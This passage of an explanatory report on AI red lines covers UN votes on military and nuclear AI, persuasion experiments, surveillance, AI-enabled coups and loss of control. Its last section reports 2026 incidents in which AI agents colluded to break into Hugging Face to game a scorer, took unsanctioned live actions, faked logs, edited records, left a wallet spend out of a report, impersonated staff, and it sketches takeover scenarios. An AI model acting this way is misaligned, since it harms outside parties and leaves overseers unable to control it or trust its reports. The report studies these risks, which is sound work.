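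Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that integrating AI into nuclear command would be "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Soon afterwards, 75 states at a conference on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, as ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports.

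These states would give up little by accepting a binding ban on machine launch decisions, since most of them say they don't want machines to decide. The ban could still be useful if it stopped a frightened government from changing its mind. But the satellites used to count missile silos can't inspect the software that connects them, so each state would largely have to trust the others to comply.

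The Assembly has also voted repeatedly on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons. Its resolutions are not binding, but the votes show which states object.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2024 | Military AI in general | 165 | 2 | North Korea, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
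| General Assembly, December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

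The UN General Assembly's First Committee votes on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does. In 2024 its members listed an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation and spread to non-state actors among the risks of military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Support has hardly changed since then, but the United States and Israel have joined the opponents. Both voted against an October 2026 resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

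### The 2026 review conference

A month later, from 16 to 21 November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for the conference they hold every five years. The 1980 convention, which has 128 member states, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It covers only conventional weapons, so even a strong result would not have applied to nuclear command.

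The members had a text to work from, in which a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, though not on whether it should be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

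But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Russia, the United States and Israel led the opposition to a binding instrument, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said participants had settled on "develop" instead. CNA gives the word as "elaborate". ABC Color's description of the result as the opening of formal negotiations therefore goes too far.

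The experts now have until 2028 to produce an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to A News. Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, as it had in ICRC (2021) after the previous review conference. The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts must now draft an instrument, but the countries that blocked a binding text in November can do so again in 2028.

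### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a new treaty point out that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. An attack that doesn't distinguish soldiers from civilians is illegal whether a person or a machine aims the gun, and a commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will hit already breaks the law. Since 2019, the convention's members have accepted principles under which humans remain responsible at all times. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the American delegation at the 2021 conference said it preferred a non-binding text, which would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour. The article adds that Russia traditionally doesn't want to commit itself in advance, and that both countries have large arms industries to protect. Those motives don't make the legal argument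 wrong. A broad ban would also rule out any machine that could save civilians by identifying targets better than a frightened soldier.

The ICRC replies that the law is hard to obey with a weapon whose effects nobody can predict or limit. A commander has to judge whether an attack would do too much harm to civilians, which requires knowing roughly where and when it will happen. General rules state the result armies must achieve but not how much control they must keep over their weapons, so two armies can follow very different practices and both claim to comply. States have settled such questions in advance, as when they banned blinding lasers under this same convention.

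The ICRC proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and restricting the rest. "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," its legal director, Cordula Droege, says in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. States could keep air-defence systems that shoot down missiles, for example.

In November 2026 the ICRC added that rules on weapons had become more urgent because AI systems had shown they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. Recent incidents support this, but they involved general-purpose agents with access to the internet. Many autonomous weapons run much simpler software, which could misidentify a target but not plan a break-in. These incidents will become more relevant if armies put general-purpose models into their weapons.

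The treaty's supporters have the better argument on the spread of these weapons. The laws of war mainly govern how armies fight, and a criminal gang that buys a thousand drones would ignore both those laws and a treaty. But a treaty could forbid states to produce or export autonomous weapons that target people, which would leave the gang with fewer places to buy them.

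## Mass manipulation, surveillance and concentrated power

Mass manipulation, surveillance and the seizure of power by a small group mainly damage a society's ability to govern itself, whereas a pandemic or a nuclear war would kill people directly. People vote based on lies, stop criticising officials who can read their messages, or lose any means of removing the people in charge. These harms usually build up over years, so there may be no single event that makes the public realise it has waited too long.

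One reason campaigners give for banning AI-enabled mass surveillance and manipulation is that they violate rights. A state that tracks a journalist's every movement wrongs her even if it tracks nobody else. Like the dignity argument against autonomous weapons, this argument doesn't depend on any estimate of deaths.

A misled or captured society also can't correct its other mistakes, because it relies on voters, courts, journalists and scientists to notice that a technology is dangerous and get it stopped. To use invented figures, if a well-informed democracy stopped nine out of ten dangerous AI projects in time and a badly misled one stopped only seven, the share that go ahead would triple, from 10% to 30%. Nobody has measured this effect, but it is the main reason to count manipulation as a catastrophic risk.

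One weakness of the argument is that dictatorships can be quite good at banning things. A dictator could close every AI laboratory in the country overnight, though he often has no one willing to tell him that his own project is dangerous. Some people who worry about catastrophe also defend surveillance. Bostrom proposed constant worldwide surveillance as protection against easily made weapons, so a policy against one danger on the campaigners' list could bring about another.

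A slow harm is a stronger reason for a ban when it damages the elections, courts and newspapers that people would use to change course. Other slow harms are normally a poor reason for one, since people can see the damage and respond. For example, a party that loses an election to a dishonest campaign can run again.

### How many votes a campaign could move

The effect of a persuasion campaign is roughly the product of three numbers: how many people it reaches, how far it shifts them on average, and how much of the shift lasts until it matters. Suppose a campaign reaches 10 million people in an electorate of 50 million. The average shift is 3 points, meaning that three in every 100 people reached change their vote, and half of the shift lasts until election day. Then

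10,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 150,000 votes,

which is 0.3% of the electorate. If those voters switch from one candidate to the other and everyone votes, the gap between the two changes by 0.6 points. That would decide a very close election and no other. A campaign that reached all 50 million voters would move 1.5%.

Doubling a campaign's audience has the same effect as doubling its persuasiveness, and AI may increase persuasiveness much more than reach. If opponents run their own campaigns and reach the same voters with equally good tools, most of the effect cancels out, so the danger is greatest when only one side has the tools.

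### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on how much AI chatbots shift people's political views. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

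In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, although many people fear that AI will win votes by tailoring its arguments to each voter. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better, making it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.

The claims were often inaccurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when the model was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors do not seem to make the models persuasive, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. A rule against false statements would therefore improve accuracy but do little to limit AI's influence.

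*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI with human persuaders, whom these earlier experiments did not include. Commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI competed against people in text conversations with members of the British public, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

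| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to a chat unrelated to politics. None of the 275 debaters and members of the public had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

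AI's advantage came mostly from speed. A debater took 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a typical AI conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. People's impression that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was inaccurate.

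AI could also persuade people to give money. In the final experiment, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the canvassers' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, so its results deserve a little more caution than the main ones.

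A lasting shift of 1.9 points among the 10 million people in the example would move 190,000 votes, or 0.38%. This estimate is close to the invented figure and probably too high, because a one-point rise in agreement with a policy does not necessarily produce a one-point rise in votes. Someone whose support for a new tax rises from 40 to 53 may still vote for the same party.

The calculation also assumes that 10 million people each spend 14 minutes, the typical length of these conversations, arguing about politics with a stranger. Human canvassers would need 2.3 million hours to do this, or about 1,300 people working full time for a year. AI removes this labour, but voters would still have to spend the 14 minutes. The participants did so because the researchers paid them. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would have a larger lasting effect.

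### Why elections have changed less than people feared

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI had little influence on the results of the 2024 elections, although some commentators had predicted that it would ruin them. They argue that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more. People vote according to long-standing loyalties, income, social groups and the state of the country, and most never see any particular piece of propaganda. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on advertising and campaign contact in American general elections, which found an average effect of zero on voters' choice of candidate. Campaigns and their supporters spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 elections in the United States, so a shortage of persuasive material can hardly have limited them.

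Some people have used AI to deceive voters. Up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The article adds that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

The sceptics' evidence is good, but it mainly concerns advertising and the models of 2024. Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. Many voters now consult AI on their own initiative. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a contest on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI summary in a search engine. The company behind a popular chatbot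 already has the audience that a campaign would have to find. UA.NEWS's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Have Strengthened Election Security Against AI-Driven Disinformation* puts ChatGPT's audience at a billion users.

This makes the developer's influence a greater worry than the campaigns'. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could decide which positions its models will argue for, and so gain power even if every party had equal access to them. But if persuasive AI is cheap and neutral, a small charity could compete with a rich opponent. The experiments can't show which effect will be larger.

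The American midterm elections of November 2026 had far more AI content. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua. These figures measure campaign spending and don't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind. The $137 million is also small next to the $15 billion spent overall in 2024.

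The reach model leaves out at least one real harm. *When Seeing Isn't Believing*, in the Jewish Exponent, warns that once anyone can produce a convincing fake, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated. This could help corrupt officials without changing anyone's opinion about policy.

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues, describes networks of AI personas, each with its own history and style, that join online communities and coordinate with each other. They might persuade people by making a fringe opinion look popular, even with bad arguments. The paper is a warning about what the technology allows, and does not measure how many people such a network would convince. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold two-way conversations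 with the public, but a single chatbot answering voters falls far short of a coordinated network posing as a majority.

### What a ban on superhuman persuasion would cover

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would prohibit deploying AI systems whose persuasive abilities "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" and that are used to manipulate large populations. Some participants at the Athens Roundtable's London session wanted to go further and bar the public release of any system shown to be capable of shifting users' beliefs, or making users emotionally attached to it, on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of them.

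To enforce either version, regulators would need a test. The Future Society suggests uplift studies that compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. The 2026 experiments come close to this, and the results depend heavily on what the regulator measures. If the test is how far one text conversation shifts opinions on the same day, several models already on the market have passed it, but AI's lead shrinks to 1.5 points if the test is the shift that remains after several months. On donations, AI had a large lead on the day but no detectable lead four and a half months later.

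The regulator must also decide which humans count as experts. The debaters achieved nearly twice the shift of random members of the public, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test politicians, experienced salespeople or negotiators. They also tested only strangers, and people may trust their own doctor or a close friend more than any chatbot. A face-to-face conversation might also turn out differently.

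Whether a model is superhumanly persuasive depends on how fast it writes. The same systems beat the best debaters at full speed but only matched them at human speed. A company could therefore comply with a ban on superhuman persuasion by making its chatbot answer slowly and briefly, though this would also make the chatbot much less useful for everything else.

A ban limited to the most capable models would miss part of the danger. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, and used it to select replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could do the same with a model that runs on a laptop and that no company could switch off.

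The most serious objection concerns lawful speech. A health ministry might run a chatbot that convinces hesitant parents to vaccinate their children, offering more patience and more facts than nurses have time for. The chatbot would be more persuasive than experts and would reach a large population. Whether it manipulates parents depends on whether its claims are true and whether parents know who is behind it, and a persuasion test measures neither. The same applies to the chatbot that raised money for Save the Children.

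The word "manipulate" in the Global Call's example is supposed to protect such cases, but in many countries the official interpreting it would belong to the party that the disputed speech attacks. The Jewish Exponent editorial argues that a ban on AI in campaigns would invite abuse, and that Congress should instead require campaigns to disclose altered depictions of candidates. Only about a quarter of the AI advertisements in the midterms had such a disclosure. With a label, voters at least know what they are looking at, but research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

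Two narrower bans avoid most of these problems. The first, which is also among the Global Call's examples, prohibits AI that poses as a human. It would outlaw almost any network of fake personas, regardless of how persuasive it was, but would allow the health ministry's chatbot as long as the ministry disclosed that it was an AI.

The other would prohibit secret loyalties. Participants in the London session thought that unacceptable manipulation often involves a system that its developer or operator has covertly designed to serve someone other than the user. A chatbot that claims to be neutral while quietly steering its users toward a political party is deceiving them, unlike one that openly campaigns for the party. Secret loyalties are hard to prove because a developer could hide the bias in a model's training, and ordinary errors can look similar.

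Both bans rest on a person's right to know who is talking to them, not on the claim that persuasion is catastrophic. The EU already restricts some manipulative uses of AI on similar grounds. AI companies disagree about whether to track persuasion as a severe danger.

### Why children's safety is on the list

The Future Society groups children's safety with manipulation because the mechanism is similar: a system learns what keeps a person's attention and uses it to influence them. Children are easier to influence than adults, and the damage to their development may not show for years. Participants in the London session also worried about chatbots that reinforce suicidal thoughts.

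These are serious harms, but nobody has set out a plausible way in which they would kill millions of people or bring down a civilisation. The case for a ban rests on children's rights and is clearest for AI-generated sexual images of children. No number of these images is acceptable and they have no benefit to weigh against the harm, so a regulator doesn't need to estimate a probability or a death toll. States also have a legal basis for a ban in the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which obliges governments to protect children from sexual exploitation and to cooperate in doing so. Every UN member except the United States is a party to it.

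This ban also meets several of the practical conditions better than most bans aimed at catastrophic risks. What it prohibits is easy to state. The harm also crosses borders. As *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* explains, a model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can produce such images, and people can then make them wherever the model is available. A country that only punishes users would always act after the harm had occurred.

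Chatbots that befriend children are much harder to address with a ban. The harm depends on the child, accumulates over many conversations, and is difficult to trace to one product. Most proposals here call for regulation through assessments of children's rights before release, independent audits, and monitoring after release. Participants in the London session wanted to prohibit systems that encourage children to hide conversations from their caregivers. But some also warned that broad restrictions would violate children's own rights to expression and association, and would leave them unprepared for a world full of AI.

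Including children's safety probably brings in supporters who would never sign a letter about extinction, but it also makes the list harder to defend as a list of catastrophes. A campaign can reasonably ask for both kinds of ban, provided it does not use the urgency of a possible pandemic to justify a rule about chatbots for teenagers.

### Surveillance and social scoring

Monitoring a whole population used to take a lot of people. East Germany's secret police had around 90,000 full-time employees, and even more informants, in a country of 16 million. AI can transcribe phone calls, recognise faces in camera footage and list everyone who attended a protest, so a government now needs far fewer people for this work.

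Mass surveillance is usually defended as a security measure, but it can be poor at identifying dangerous people. Suppose 5,000 people in a country of 50 million are planning violence, and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. It identifies 4,950 of the plotters but also wrongly flags about 500,000 other people, so only about 1 in 100 of those flagged is dangerous. This is a serious defect if the government wants to prevent attacks, but a government that wants obedience might not mind, because people who fear a false accusation are careful about what they say.

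Social scoring lets a state punish people who have broken no law. The state rates people by their general behaviour and uses the rating to decide, for example, whether they may board a train or rent a flat.

The organisers of the Global Call cite UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance as proof that red lines can win universal support. This proof is weaker than it sounds because the recommendation has no legal force, the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time, and any government can reject "mass surveillance" while describing its own cameras as crime prevention.

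The UN's human rights chief told the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that digital surveillance is becoming a more powerful tool of repression in Angola, Myanmar and Serbia (Türk (2026), in *Volker Türk opening statement*).

A treaty would need a more precise rule. According to The Future Society, participants in the London session discussed a ban on using AI to monitor, profile or target people because of their political beliefs, associations or lawful speech. The ban would also cover the use of cameras and databases that a government had set up for another purpose. This rule is clearer and focuses on the use that does most damage to self-government. But applying it depends on establishing the government's reasons, and a government that arrests its critics will say it suspected them of something else.

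A deeper problem is that a state that has banned political surveillance would have to enforce the ban against itself, whereas a state that has banned biological weapons wants to catch a terrorist who tries to make one. Human rights treaties have always had this weakness, and their main remedies are outside monitors, complaints and embarrassment. A treaty could do more by placing duties on suppliers, for example by forbidding companies to export surveillance systems to police forces that use them against the opposition. But a large state that develops its own AI would escape such a rule.

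Türk called for red lines in the same speech, but he did not connect them to surveillance. He wants the countries that host AI companies, and those in the supply chain, to agree on red lines because of AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers. He said separately that AI's effects on employment and democracy also need attention. Earlier in the speech, he complained that a few men hold almost unlimited power over AI, and gave this as a reason for governments to act. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) quotes his warning that "delay only benefits the massive tech companies, their owners and enablers". The speech supports binding limits on dangerous AI but doesn't propose a ban that would reduce those men's power.

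### Rulers who need fewer people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes, and engineers to keep the electricity on. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. AI could remove this check on power by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

A society can be much safer when a crime needs many people's cooperation, and AI could weaken that protection by reducing the number needed. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently and one refusal is enough to stop it, the plot has a 0.004% chance of success. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 50, the chance rises to about 60%. The exact figures mean little, because real people watch what others do and plots can survive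 some refusals.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think that people could use AI to seize power even in established democracies. Their paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with hidden loyalties, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power step by step.

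The argument depends on AI being able to replace people in armies and ministries on a large scale. Today's systems cannot do this reliably, and armies would first have to buy and install the machines, which would give others time to object. But a dictatorship that relied on such machines might be much harder to end than an ordinary one. An ordinary dictatorship can end when the dictator dies, falls out with his generals or faces a revolt. A regime with machines for police would have fewer generals who could turn against it, and protesters could not persuade the machines to change sides.

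For now, the people who build AI can still limit its use by refusing to cooperate. The organisers of the Global Call describe a dispute in early 2026 over a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the US Department of War. The contract barred the department from using Anthropic's AI to watch the American public en masse or to run weapons without human control, and the company refused to lift those limits. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their companies to hold to the same limits. These employees have influence because their companies need them, and they will have less of it if AI takes over most of the work of building AI. The episode is also uncomfortable because a private company was deciding what an elected government could do with the company's technology.

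None of the Global Call's ten examples directly prohibits using AI to seize power. Such a ban would be easy to agree on, since coups are already illegal nearly everywhere, but hard to apply, since people who succeed in one usually escape punishment. A useful red line would have to apply well before a coup, for instance by prohibiting military and police AI that obeys an individual instead of the law, and by requiring outside experts to check such systems for hidden loyalties.

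Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly recommend measures short of a ban: rules against misuse inside AI projects, audits, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want developers to share access to their best systems, so that no small group has an exclusive advantage. This conflicts with the advice on pandemics and cyberattacks, where wide access is the danger. Supervised access for legislatures, courts and several competing agencies might be a workable compromise, since it would spread power without giving everyone a dangerous model.

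An international ban on advanced AI could itself concentrate power. Someone would have to control the permitted chips, inspect laboratories and decide who may continue research. If one government or a few licensed companies kept the only powerful systems for approved purposes, they would have the exclusive access that makes it easier to seize power. To guard against this, a treaty would need to limit the enforcers as well as the developers.

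### Why mass unemployment leads to no ban

Workers also have leverage over the powerful because they can strike and because governments depend on taxes that come mostly from workers' wages and spending. If AI did most of the work, a government could ignore the public with less risk to itself. This loss of leverage, which is different from the usual worry about lost income, is the strongest reason to count mass unemployment as a threat to self-government.

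None of the Global Call's ten examples would ban job losses from AI, perhaps because there is no single act to prohibit. Job losses are also easier to repair than most other harms to self-government. A government can support or retrain people who lose their jobs, or give everyone a share of the profits. It may fail to do so, but it has the means, whereas no payment can undo a coup or a pandemic.

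The same act also causes both the harm and the benefit. When a hospital replaces its billing clerks with software, the clerks lose their jobs and patients may pay less. Anyone drafting a ban would have to specify how many jobs a company may automate, over what period, and whether a new firm that never hired any clerks would violate the ban. States have seldom tried to stop machines from replacing workers in general, and most would now regret it if they had succeeded a century ago.

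Cooperation between states could still help, because a country that taxes automation heavily may lose companies to one that doesn't. Campaigners describe the same race to the bottom on safety. The natural answer is an agreement on minimum taxes rather than a ban.

Only a development ban would prevent the job losses themselves, and some supporters of a ban on superintelligence cite economic displacement as a reason. But a ban that began at superintelligence would not protect the jobs of translators or junior programmers, because an AI system can replace them without exceeding the best humans in nearly everything.

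## Loss of human control over AI systems

Loss of control means that an AI system does something its operators never asked for, and they notice too late or can't stop it. Unlike most of the dangers described so far, it doesn't require a person who uses AI to do harm. The evidence for it came mainly from theory and staged tests until the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that work through long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of real companies.

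People use "loss of control" to mean two different things. In September 2026, a UN scientific panel described it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Others use it for any case in which an agent oversteps its instructions. By that looser standard, Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 11.3 reported incidents a day in the month to 7 August. California, which has sued OpenAI, counts 80 incidents at that company alone, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An agent deleting the wrong file does not justify a treaty, so the case for a ban depends on whether such incidents can grow into what the UN panel describes.

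### From a mistake to a catastrophe

That would take five steps:

1. An AI system pursues something its operators did not intend.
2. It acts on this with real access, for example to the internet, a company's servers or a bank account.
3. It hides what it is doing or resists correction.
4. It gains resources, such as money, passwords and computing power, or makes copies of itself.
5. Stopping it becomes very costly or impossible.

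An AI system could escape human control without malice. If developers train it to finish its tasks almost regardless of the consequences, it may treat security rules as obstacles. It may also try to gain computing power and avoid being shut down, because both help with nearly every task.

Chin distinguishes between sudden and gradual loss of control. In the gradual kind, companies and governments might hand over so much work to AI that they could no longer take it back, even if no system ever broke a rule. The incidents of 2026 are evidence only about the sudden kind.

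### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Three researchers from the nonprofit METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to find out why, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

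Many of these agents had an impossible task. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not raise their scores.

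Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. When another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, a third set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026).

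The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand their significance. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. An OpenAI alert led to an investigation on 19 July, and the company realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI stopped the tests and later said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" its rogue model, according to Quartz (2026).

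### Incidents elsewhere

On 28 July, about two weeks after the attack, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own tests had been targeting real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts at a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code.

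AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so no agent escaped containment. Faulty instructions in some runs also implied that no legitimate solution existed, though agents misbehaved in some runs without this fault too. The rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. They may be unreliable even for this exercise, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

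Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that gave them internet access by mistake, and by September it had disclosed a fourth case. According to Hindustan Times, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information after it tried and failed to abort the task.

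More cases followed in the autumn:

- **An abandoned task.** On 17 October an OpenAI research model that was supposed to write about health and fitness instead prepared scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised address. This happened in training, just after the system had condensed its record of the work so far. The model never ran the scripts, and automated monitoring caught them, according to KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026). OpenAI suspects a side effect of safety training but isn't sure.
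- **A late discovery.** In September OpenAI found that a model had spent test tokens from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet in June. The tokens were worthless, but the model had left the matter out of its report on the task, according to Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*.
- **An impossible order.** Also in October, the research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents never to give up on a task that had no solution. They probed the live website of another research group, Epoch AI, and some posed as its staff. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* says that some of the agents returned to the real site after the researchers had moved them to a copy. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm.

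Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company can therefore hold back a model over such a problem without a treaty requiring it to, though this is only one case.

### How far the agents got

| Step | Seen by late 2026 | Not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended aim | Agents tried to fool a scorer; one abandoned its task for another | A lasting aim unrelated to any task |
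| Real access | Break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere | – |
| Hiding or resisting | Faked log entries, edited posts, incomplete reports | A fight against shutdown |
| Resources or copies | Stolen passwords, control of servers, pooled work | A model that copied itself to outside computers and kept running there |
| Too costly to stop | Days or weeks before anyone understood the problem | A system that people tried and failed to stop |

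The evidence of concealment is weaker than it appears. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These were small, obvious trials aimed at the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". However, people read the same logs, so a technique that fools a scorer could mislead them too.

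The agents' motive supports both sides. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). A system designed only to finish a task has little reason to continue once the task is done, and the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. But the first step of the threat model does not require hostility, and Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in regardless of the motive.

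In Cotra's personal view, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the simple cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. In late August Cotra expected that within six months agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit its newer models, while the company and eventually governments came to depend on them. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

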